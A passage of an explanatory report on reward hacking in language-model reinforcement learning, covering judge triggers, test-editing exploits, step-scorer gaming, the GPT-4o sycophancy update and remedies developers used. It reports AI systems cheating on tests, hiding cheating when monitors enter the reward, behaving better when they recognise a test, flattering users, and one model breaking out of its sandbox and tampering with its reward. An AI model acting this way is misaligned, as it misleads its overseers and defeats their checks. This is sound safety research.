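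Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this with language-model judges. Researchers searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Across ten training runs, false positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, which suggests that a few very bad runs had inflated the average. The fine-tuned judges also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

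When the researchers searched again, they found new triggers that fooled the hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

That may still be enough protection on easier problems. As with the "python" trigger that worked only some of the time, the policy should come to favor solving problems over using a trigger that works 31% of the time once it solves more than 31% of them. On problems that the policy almost never solves, even the 8.75% trigger is worth learning. Adversarial training therefore works best when the policy has a reasonable chance of earning the reward by solving the problem.

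A different method added cut-off responses, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. This reduced the success rate of a known set of triggers to 0.1%, but the researchers never used the judge to train a policy. Offline tests like this can overstate robustness. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that withstood a direct attack, but a policy still learned to exploit it.

The same back-and-forth works for test suites. Rajan describes a system in which one model attacks the tests and another repairs them. The system cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking a set of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. Conventional repairs can also work well. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders for tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their task success.

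### Undoing what the policy has learned

A policy may keep using an exploit after a patch stops rewarding it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied how to remove or prevent this behavior. Their task is an arithmetic game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the problem, or making the test always pass.

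The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only examples that passed the test. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, 1.2% of the examples had passed by cheating, and two of six models soon began exploiting the reward. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating in 96% of its answers.

The habit spread to tasks without an editable test file. Before any of this training, a language-model monitor flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as written only to satisfy the visible tests. Afterwards, it flagged 38%. Repairing the arithmetic environment at that point would not have fixed the problem on HumanEval.

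Khalifa and colleagues then compared four remedies on this model.

| Remedy | What it requires | Cheating | True performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove cheating examples before any training | Correct marks for the examples, once | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Reduce the reward for cheating | A detector running throughout training | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Inoculation prompting | An added instruction during training | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers |
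| Tell the model not to change the tests | An added instruction during training | Below 20% | About 40% with a mild instruction, zero with a strict one |

Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to use the loophole during training and removing that instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate cheating with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. This nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, but it did not fix the reward, so the model still cheated during training instead of practicing the real task.

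Penalties preserved performance better. They subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the usual reward of 1 whenever the model cheated, and larger penalties worked better. Penalties also reduced cheating on another benchmark, HumanEval, from 38% to 15%.

But none of these penalties made cheating worse than an honest failure, which gets a reward of 0. This matters more with GRPO, which usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains only cheats and failures, that division cancels the penalty, and cheating gets the same advantage as it would without one. On problems that the policy can't solve, a developer therefore needs to remove the whole reward for cheating.

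Detection was easy in this environment because the model could cheat only by editing a file, which a simple file comparison would reveal. Most exploits leave no such record. If a detector misses some of them, training will reinforce the ones it misses.

Removing the cheating examples was clearly the best remedy here, but it works only before the policy learns from them. The filter also has to use the true objective, because the original filter kept the cheats by using the same test that they exploited. If the policy learned the exploit during reinforcement learning, the equivalent remedy is to return to a copy of the policy saved before that happened and repair the reward before resuming.

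### What developers do now

Anthropic has done this on a large scale. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), the company reports that in February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, and kept adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this and changed the environments (the tasks and their reward checks) before continuing.

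By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and set a common specification for rewards. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems including exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors, and it restored them only after they had been repaired and had passed a new review.

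Automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but these stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

Checking a simple random sample can catch some faults that elaborate systems miss. The overhaul also dealt with environments that had accidentally exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have revealed this fault, since it affected 8% of environments and the sample would contain about eight cases.

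Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be exploitable, to see what they could do if left unrepaired. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than any production model that Anthropic tested. This is strong evidence that exploitable rewards can cause serious misbehaviour, but the experiment concentrated flaws that would normally make up a small part of training. Anthropic doesn't consider exploitable rewards the only cause of its models' failures.

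OpenAI has also identified its training environments as a source of problems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pause the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has built a similar tool. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic said that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

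### How often current models cheat

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The results come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a study by the AI safety company Gray Swan. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the study tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

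These figures show large differences between developers. They don't show that cheating has fallen over time, because that would require giving the same test to older and newer models from each developer.

Earlier tests found no clear decline in cheating across successive GPT models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat and that models did not reliably report it. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 475 attempts and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences between the three could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

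A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

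Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's own tasks, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's. Fable 5.2 averaged about 10%, but it also exploited a weak grader in an ordinary programming benchmark not designed to catch cheating. A model's low cheating rate on someone else's test is therefore a poor reason for a developer to skip auditing their own reward.

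## Process supervision and what it can and cannot catch

The repairs described so far change how a verifier checks a result. A developer can also check the steps the policy took to reach the result, and reward those steps alongside or instead of the final answer. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer.

Suppose a policy has to simplify 16/64 and writes two steps:

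1. Both 16 and 64 contain a 6.
2. Crossing out the 6s leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but the method isn't valid. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3.

A verifier that compares the answer with a key gives a 1 both to this solution and to one that divides the top and bottom by 16, so training reinforces both methods equally. A step scorer, usually called a process reward model, instead estimates the probability that each step is correct. If it scores the first solution's two steps at 0.98 and 0.05, and the developer multiplies the scores, that solution gets 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. A valid solution with step scores of 0.97 and 0.98 gets about 0.95, so training favours the valid method.

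Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the answer alone can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A better answer key would not fix this, because the answer is already right. Whether the equal score is an error depends on the true objective. Gupta and Joshi count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive only if the designers want valid reasoning.

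### The early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the share of right answers that people judged to contain at least one wrong step.

In every row of the table, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a vote or a reward model helped choose one.

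| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
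| Imitation of human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows have almost the same final-answer error, but the one that learned only from final answers made many more mistakes in its reasoning. In one solution, it wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the right answer.

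The step scorer was barely better than the reward model trained on final answers. That reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but it agreed with final-answer labels only 77% of the time, even though it was trained on them. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps might lead to good results more often.

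The reasoning-error figures are also rough. The 3.8% in the last row is an average over two raters. It would be 0.5% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it and 7.1% if one rater was enough, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step-level scoring on harder problems. They started from GPT-4 and collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. They then compared three ways of choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. A reward model trained on the step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, a reward model trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%.

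That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two scorers were trained on different solutions. But step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained all the scorers on the same solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large step scorer again did better, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

To get more from their labellers, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current step scorer rated highly. This resembles the adversarial training described in the previous section. In the smaller experiment, a similar way of choosing solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

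These results concern the quality of reasoning and selection among answers, not whether a policy trained against the step scorer would learn to exploit it. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the policy unchanged. Choosing the best of 1,860 answers gives a KL divergence from that policy of at most 6.5 nats, and it can only find exploits that the policy already produces.

Uesato and colleagues trained a policy against their step scorer, but optimized it only mildly. At each step, the policy wrote 96 candidates and the scorer picked one. The policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions. After five rounds, the researchers kept the version with the best final-answer accuracy, so they would probably have discarded any version whose accuracy had dropped because of gaming.

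### Training against a step scorer

Later studies applied much more pressure. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using a step scorer called Skywork as the only source of reward. This produced the policy mentioned earlier that lost 43% of its reward gain after rephrasing. During training the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above about 4%.

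The researchers then had another language model reword the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average step-scorer reward |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The remaining 57% can't have come mostly from better mathematics either, since accuracy hardly improved, so 43% is probably a low estimate of how much of the gain was undeserved.

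An ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from a standard benchmark, the scores from a larger version of Skywork fell by only 0.02 on average. The policy had learned styles that were rare in the benchmark solutions.

A second step scorer, made by the Qwen team, failed in a simpler way. It looks for the first wrong step, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Because that sentence contained no mistakes, it earned a reward of 1.0, and accuracy fell to zero.

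The Qwen scorer had seemed the safer of the two. A string of 100 tokens designed to fool the small Skywork scorer raised its average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92, but the same kind of attack lowered the Qwen scorer's average. One other test hinted at the problem. Deleting the question reduced the Qwen scorer's scores by only 0.07 on average, so they evidently depended little on what the steps were supposed to solve.

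These were harsh conditions, since the policy could solve almost none of the problems and the reward didn't check its answers. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used easier problems in *VeriGate* and still saw a large failure. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary answer verifier and rewarded another only with the product of its step scores. The first copy got 71.1% on GSM8K and the second got 31.2%. A similar pair of 7-billion-parameter models showed no such gap, at 92.3% and 92.0%, so training on step scores doesn't always cause this failure.

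### Combining step scores with a verifier

Agrawal and colleagues avoided the failure by using the step scorer only when every attempt at a problem was wrong. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the policy learns from the verifier's marks alone, so a wrong answer can never receive a higher reward than a right answer in the same group, however high its step score.

They also changed how the policy learns from the step scores. Instead of multiplying them into one reward for the whole solution, they give each step the sum of its own score and those of all later steps. Suppose two failed attempts have these scores:

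| Attempt | Step scores | Sums from each step onwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The average of the six sums is 0.63. Training therefore makes the first two steps of attempt A more likely and the other four steps less likely. The policy can learn from a promising start even though the answer was wrong.

The next table gives the results for the small model. The last column is the average over all six of their mathematics tests.

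| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Six-test average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step sums only | 67.7% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step sums, only when every attempt fails | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

Restricting when the step scorer counts was enough to prevent the collapse. It improved modestly on the verifier alone, by an average of 3.0 points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. Most of the small model's gain came from a single test.

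Agrawal and colleagues also argue that their method resists gaming because raising every step's score equally has no effect on training. That seems unlikely to explain much, because GRPO already cancels any equal change in the rewards for a group of answers, and the model trained on the product of step scores collapsed anyway. If only some attempts used an exploit, they would still receive higher rewards than the rest.

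The step scorer keeps a lot of influence under this arrangement. The small model failed every attempt on 46% of the training problems at first, and on 40% after one pass of ordinary training. The policy depends on the step scorer for these problems, which are the hardest, and Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched true correctness much less well on harder problem sets.

To see whether the policy was gaming the step scorer on hard problems, they had a different step scorer mark the same answers.

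| Training | Score from the training scorer | Score from the other scorer | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| Step-by-step sums, only when every attempt fails | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first policy had clearly learned to produce what one particular scorer rewards. The second shows much less sign of this, but it solved no more of the problems, and the evidence that it reasoned better comes from another step scorer.

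The arrangement also gives up the original advantage of process supervision. If a policy simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s, the verifier accepts the correct answer and the step score doesn't affect the reward. To catch this error, a developer needs the reverse arrangement, in which steps earn reward only when the result passes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one such method for programming, which rewards good reasoning only if the program runs successfully.

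The two arrangements protect against different exploits, assuming the step scorer can recognise the invalid step.

| Reward | Right answer from an invalid step | Sentence with no mistakes and no answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier only | Full | None |
| Step scorer only | Low | High |
| Step scorer only when every attempt fails | Full | High if every attempt fails, otherwise none |
| Verifier, plus step scores for accepted answers | Reduced | None |

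The last arrangement is the safest of the four against both exploits, but it gives the policy nothing to learn from on problems it can't yet solve. It also fails if the policy learns to present an invalid step persuasively.

Another option is to check steps with a program instead of a neural network. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer reintroduces the vulnerability to gaming that verifiable rewards were meant to remove. It proposes automatic checks based on the input and output types that each operation declares. Persuasive wording can't get a step through such a check, but the check covers only what the developer specified. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 is an invalid step, but a check on types alone would accept it because both the input and the output are fractions.

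### What step scores do for noise

Process supervision can also help when the problem is too little information. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time (0.99^8), and the policy then learns nothing from the verifier's marks. Lightman and colleagues add that most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so learning that another solution is wrong has little value, and learning where it first went wrong has much more.

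The step labels also contain errors. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong.

A low error rate per step adds up over a long solution. Suppose a step scorer randomly rejects 5% of good steps and accepts 10% of bad ones, and a solution passes only if every step passes. The table compares correct solutions with solutions that contain one bad step.

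| Steps in the solution | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions passed | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 0.54 |

At a fixed length, this noise would mainly slow learning. But the policy can vary how many steps it writes, and fewer steps mean fewer chances of rejection. Random errors in the step scores therefore create a systematic bias towards short answers in the reward for the whole solution. Adding the scores up could instead favour padding.

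Human step labels are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model continues the solution from a given step many times and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. This adds sampling noise, which more continuations would reduce. If a good step leads to the right answer 20% of the time, eight continuations will all fail 17% of the time.

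Labeling a step by whether its continuations reach the correct answer can bring back the false positives that process supervision was supposed to remove. For example, once a policy has simplified 16/64 by crossing out the 6s, almost every continuation ends in the correct answer, 1/4, so the method labels the invalid step as good. A developer who wants to block invalid routes needs at least some labels from people or programs that judge the step itself.

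A fixed step scorer also becomes less accurate as training changes the policy, according to evidence that Gupta and Joshi cite.

### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

Language models used to detect gaming can read a policy's written reasoning as well as its outputs. They serve as a diagnostic as long as their findings don't affect the reward.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes this use in training a reasoning model on programming tasks. GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and actions and caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the actions. The model found two exploits that worked in nearly all its training environments. The cheating rate fell sharply after staff noticed each one and fixed the bug behind it.

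OpenAI also found that penalising visible signs of cheating can make the remaining cheating harder to see. Once a detector is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent check, because a fall in alarms may mean that the policy is cheating less or only that it is hiding its cheating better. If developers instead fix the bug that the policy exploits, hiding earns no extra reward, so a fall in alarms is much better evidence that the policy is cheating less.

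The same reasoning applies to step scorers. The policy that scored 0.51 with its training scorer and 0.03 with another would have looked like a success to a developer who had only the first.

A monitor can miss problems even when its output isn't used in the reward. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model's written steps don't necessarily represent the computation that produces its answer, so finding a problem in the steps is stronger evidence than finding none. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, but that this advantage may not last if developers change how they train models.

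Accidentally grading a model's reasoning during training doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI investigated after discovering that it had mistakenly let some models' reasoning affect their rewards, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made them much harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

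## Cases where the wrong remedy was chosen

Few developers have published accounts of misreading a reward error. OpenAI has described two cases in detail, and Sakana AI admitted to one in a short statement. In three more cases, outsiders worked out the mistake later from published results, so the original reasoning is less certain. The last case is a controlled experiment in which nobody misread the errors, though they could easily have been mistaken for gaming.

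### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

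Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call.

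OpenAI mistook a change in what the reward measured for an improvement in the model. Ratings measure whether people like an answer, but OpenAI's guidelines discourage flattery even when people like it. The user tests couldn't reveal this difference because they also relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and so shared the reward's error. Similarly, the members of an ensemble can all score the same bad feature highly.

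By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the earlier version was the better remedy because new instructions can discourage a behavior but don't remove it from the model.

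In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let more users give feedback before a release.

More ratings of the same kind would probably have made the problem worse. Suppose users approve of 53% of flattering answers and 50% of frank ones, although the frank answers are better. With 1,000 ratings of each, the measured difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the frank answers score higher by luck about 9% of the time. With 100,000 ratings of each, the standard error is 0.22 points, and the flattering answers practically always score higher.

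Long-term satisfaction is a different measurement, so it could help, but only if people eventually tire of being flattered. A test for flattery is more direct, and OpenAI said it was adding one to its release process. OpenAI could also have asked people who knew its guidelines to score the answers that users rated highest, without showing them the ratings. If those answers scored worse than ordinary ones, the ratings were rewarding the wrong thing.

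It is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs-up signal caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training the model without that signal.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a problem that took months to diagnose. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time.

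The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared outputs with and without creature words that were written for the same task during training. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words. This strongly suggests that the reward caused the habit. It doesn't quite prove that the words themselves earned the extra reward, since an answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing the words and scoring the same outputs again would have shown whether they did.

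The habit also spread to answers where the reward didn't apply. As creature words became more common with the Nerdy personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's outputs as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit there.

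Ignoring a few mentions of goblins was reasonable, but a more harmful habit could have spread in the same way. Comparing the reward for outputs with and without a suspicious word is easy enough to do when the word first becomes more common.

### Sakana AI's CUDA speedups

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and improve CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

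Outsiders then failed to reproduce the speedups. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this general type. The kernel does nothing, so it is extremely fast. It passes the correctness check because the evaluation code reads its output from memory that still holds the right answer.

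A kernel that does nothing can record a speedup. Someone who doubted the speedup might suspect noisy timing and run the kernel again, but it would be just as fast every time. Searching longer wouldn't help either, because a genuine kernel could hardly be faster.

A better test overwrites the output memory with meaningless values before running the kernel. Developers can also compare the claimed speed with the most the chip could achieve. The Stanford group published guidelines for checking whether performance claims make sense.

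Sakana AI eventually chose to repair the verifier. Its later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, acknowledges exploitable loopholes in existing kernel benchmarks and introduces a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

### Wrong answers that were right

The first case that outsiders reconstructed concerns the claim that RLVR hardly needs correct data. Besides their experiment with random rewards, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong. Its MATH-500 score came within 5 points of the score with correct keys. This and similar results encouraged the view that RLVR is robust to noise. If so, paying for better labels would be a waste of money.

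Zhu and Kang (2026) challenge this view in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They read 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise a right answer written in a different format.

To clean up the data, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a rule-based checker and GPT-5 to look for labels that matched. They removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems. They checked 100 of GPT-5's final judgements by hand and found no errors. Some right answers may remain, because a sample of 20 labels would contain 8 or more right answers only about 1% of the time if the true share were 16.4%.

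The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained with the cleaned set of wrong answer keys than when trained with correct ones, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that it learned little from the wrong keys except the format.

Training on the wrong keys still improved the model's accuracy when it had one attempt at each problem. When it had several attempts, it solved fewer problems than before training, by up to 6.1 points.

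The wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily produce matching answers. During training it earned 149% more reward than with correct keys. High reward with no improvement in ability would look like gaming to most developers, but the cause here was errors in the answer key.

Wrong answer keys can do harm even when they aren't learnable. Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as keys, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. Their experiment shows that the usual corrections for noise can't be relied on to fix learnable errors, but since random keys also did harm, it doesn't show that learnable errors are worse than random ones.

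They tested five modified training algorithms with half the keys wrong. They gave one of these, Cai and colleagues' forward correction, the true error rates so that it had the best possible chance. No algorithm beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with correct keys.

The forward correction fails because it uses the overall error rate, which doesn't show which keys are wrong. Suppose half the keys are right and the other half contain the policy's most common mistake. Half of all correct answers are then rejected, so the correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.5 and rejected answers a weight of −0.5. On a problem with a wrong key, the mistake gets 0.5 and the correct answer gets −0.5, so the policy still learns the mistake.

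Zhu and Kang then studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. They took 600 of its training examples and corrected 372, with one researcher proposing each correction and another checking it. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version.

| Training data and method | Accuracy compared with GRPO on corrected data |
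| --- | --- |
| Original data, ordinary GRPO | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |
| Original data, forward correction | 5.1 to 16.3 points lower |

This is better evidence for relabelling than the mathematics experiment, because the errors were real, the models were much larger, and the researchers used an independently corrected test set. Not every faulty dataset does serious damage, though. In the mathematics experiment, scores fell by only about 1.5 points on average when 10% of the answer keys were wrong.

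Reading 20 labels was enough to show that the original experiment had a problem. A developer can find the keys most worth correcting by checking which ones the untrained policy's answers often match.

### Length bias in reward models

Language models often write longer answers after training against a reward model. Researchers had noticed this for years but, according to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), largely dismissed it as an artefact of PPO, their training algorithm. If that were right, the remedy would be to adjust the algorithm, for example by strengthening its KL penalty.

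Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). They then grouped answers from before and after training by length and compared the rewards within each group.

On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the increase in reward remained in comparisons between answers of similar length. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

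They also trained models without a reward model, scoring each answer only by how close its length was to a target. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, according to a panel of simulated human judges.

| Dataset | Trained with a reward model | Trained with the length score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

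Even if the judges favoured long answers, that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers, but these won only 48% of the time. The length score also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the added length was therefore useful, and a remedy that only shortens answers can undo a real improvement.

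The researchers then tried remedies for both the training algorithm and the reward model. Each cell below gives the average answer length in tokens, then how often the answers beat those from standard training.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
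| Penalty for length | Training failed | Training failed | 72, 44% |
| Preference data balanced by length | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Extra pairs with mismatched answers | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

The stronger KL penalty nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers but hardly changed length on the other two datasets, and quality fell on all three. None of the changes to the training algorithm improved quality on any dataset.

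The main cause was the reward model. In the preference data, the longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the time, but the reward models turned this slight tendency into a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward. They had low confidence on most pairs, and the longer answer had won in most of the pairs where they had high confidence.

Repairing the data worked on Stack. Balancing it, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, produced much shorter answers that won 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

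The other change to the data added pairs in which an answer to the question, even a poor one, was preferred to an answer to an unrelated question. This weakened the link between length and reward without making the reward models less accurate. But it improved the final answers only on Stack, and those answers were still long. So correctly identifying the reward model as the source of the problem was not enough to fix it on every dataset.

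The comparison between answers of similar length would have shown early on that the reward model was mostly rewarding length. It needs only the reward model and answers from before and after training, so any developer can run it.

### A proof-checker bug taken for a skill

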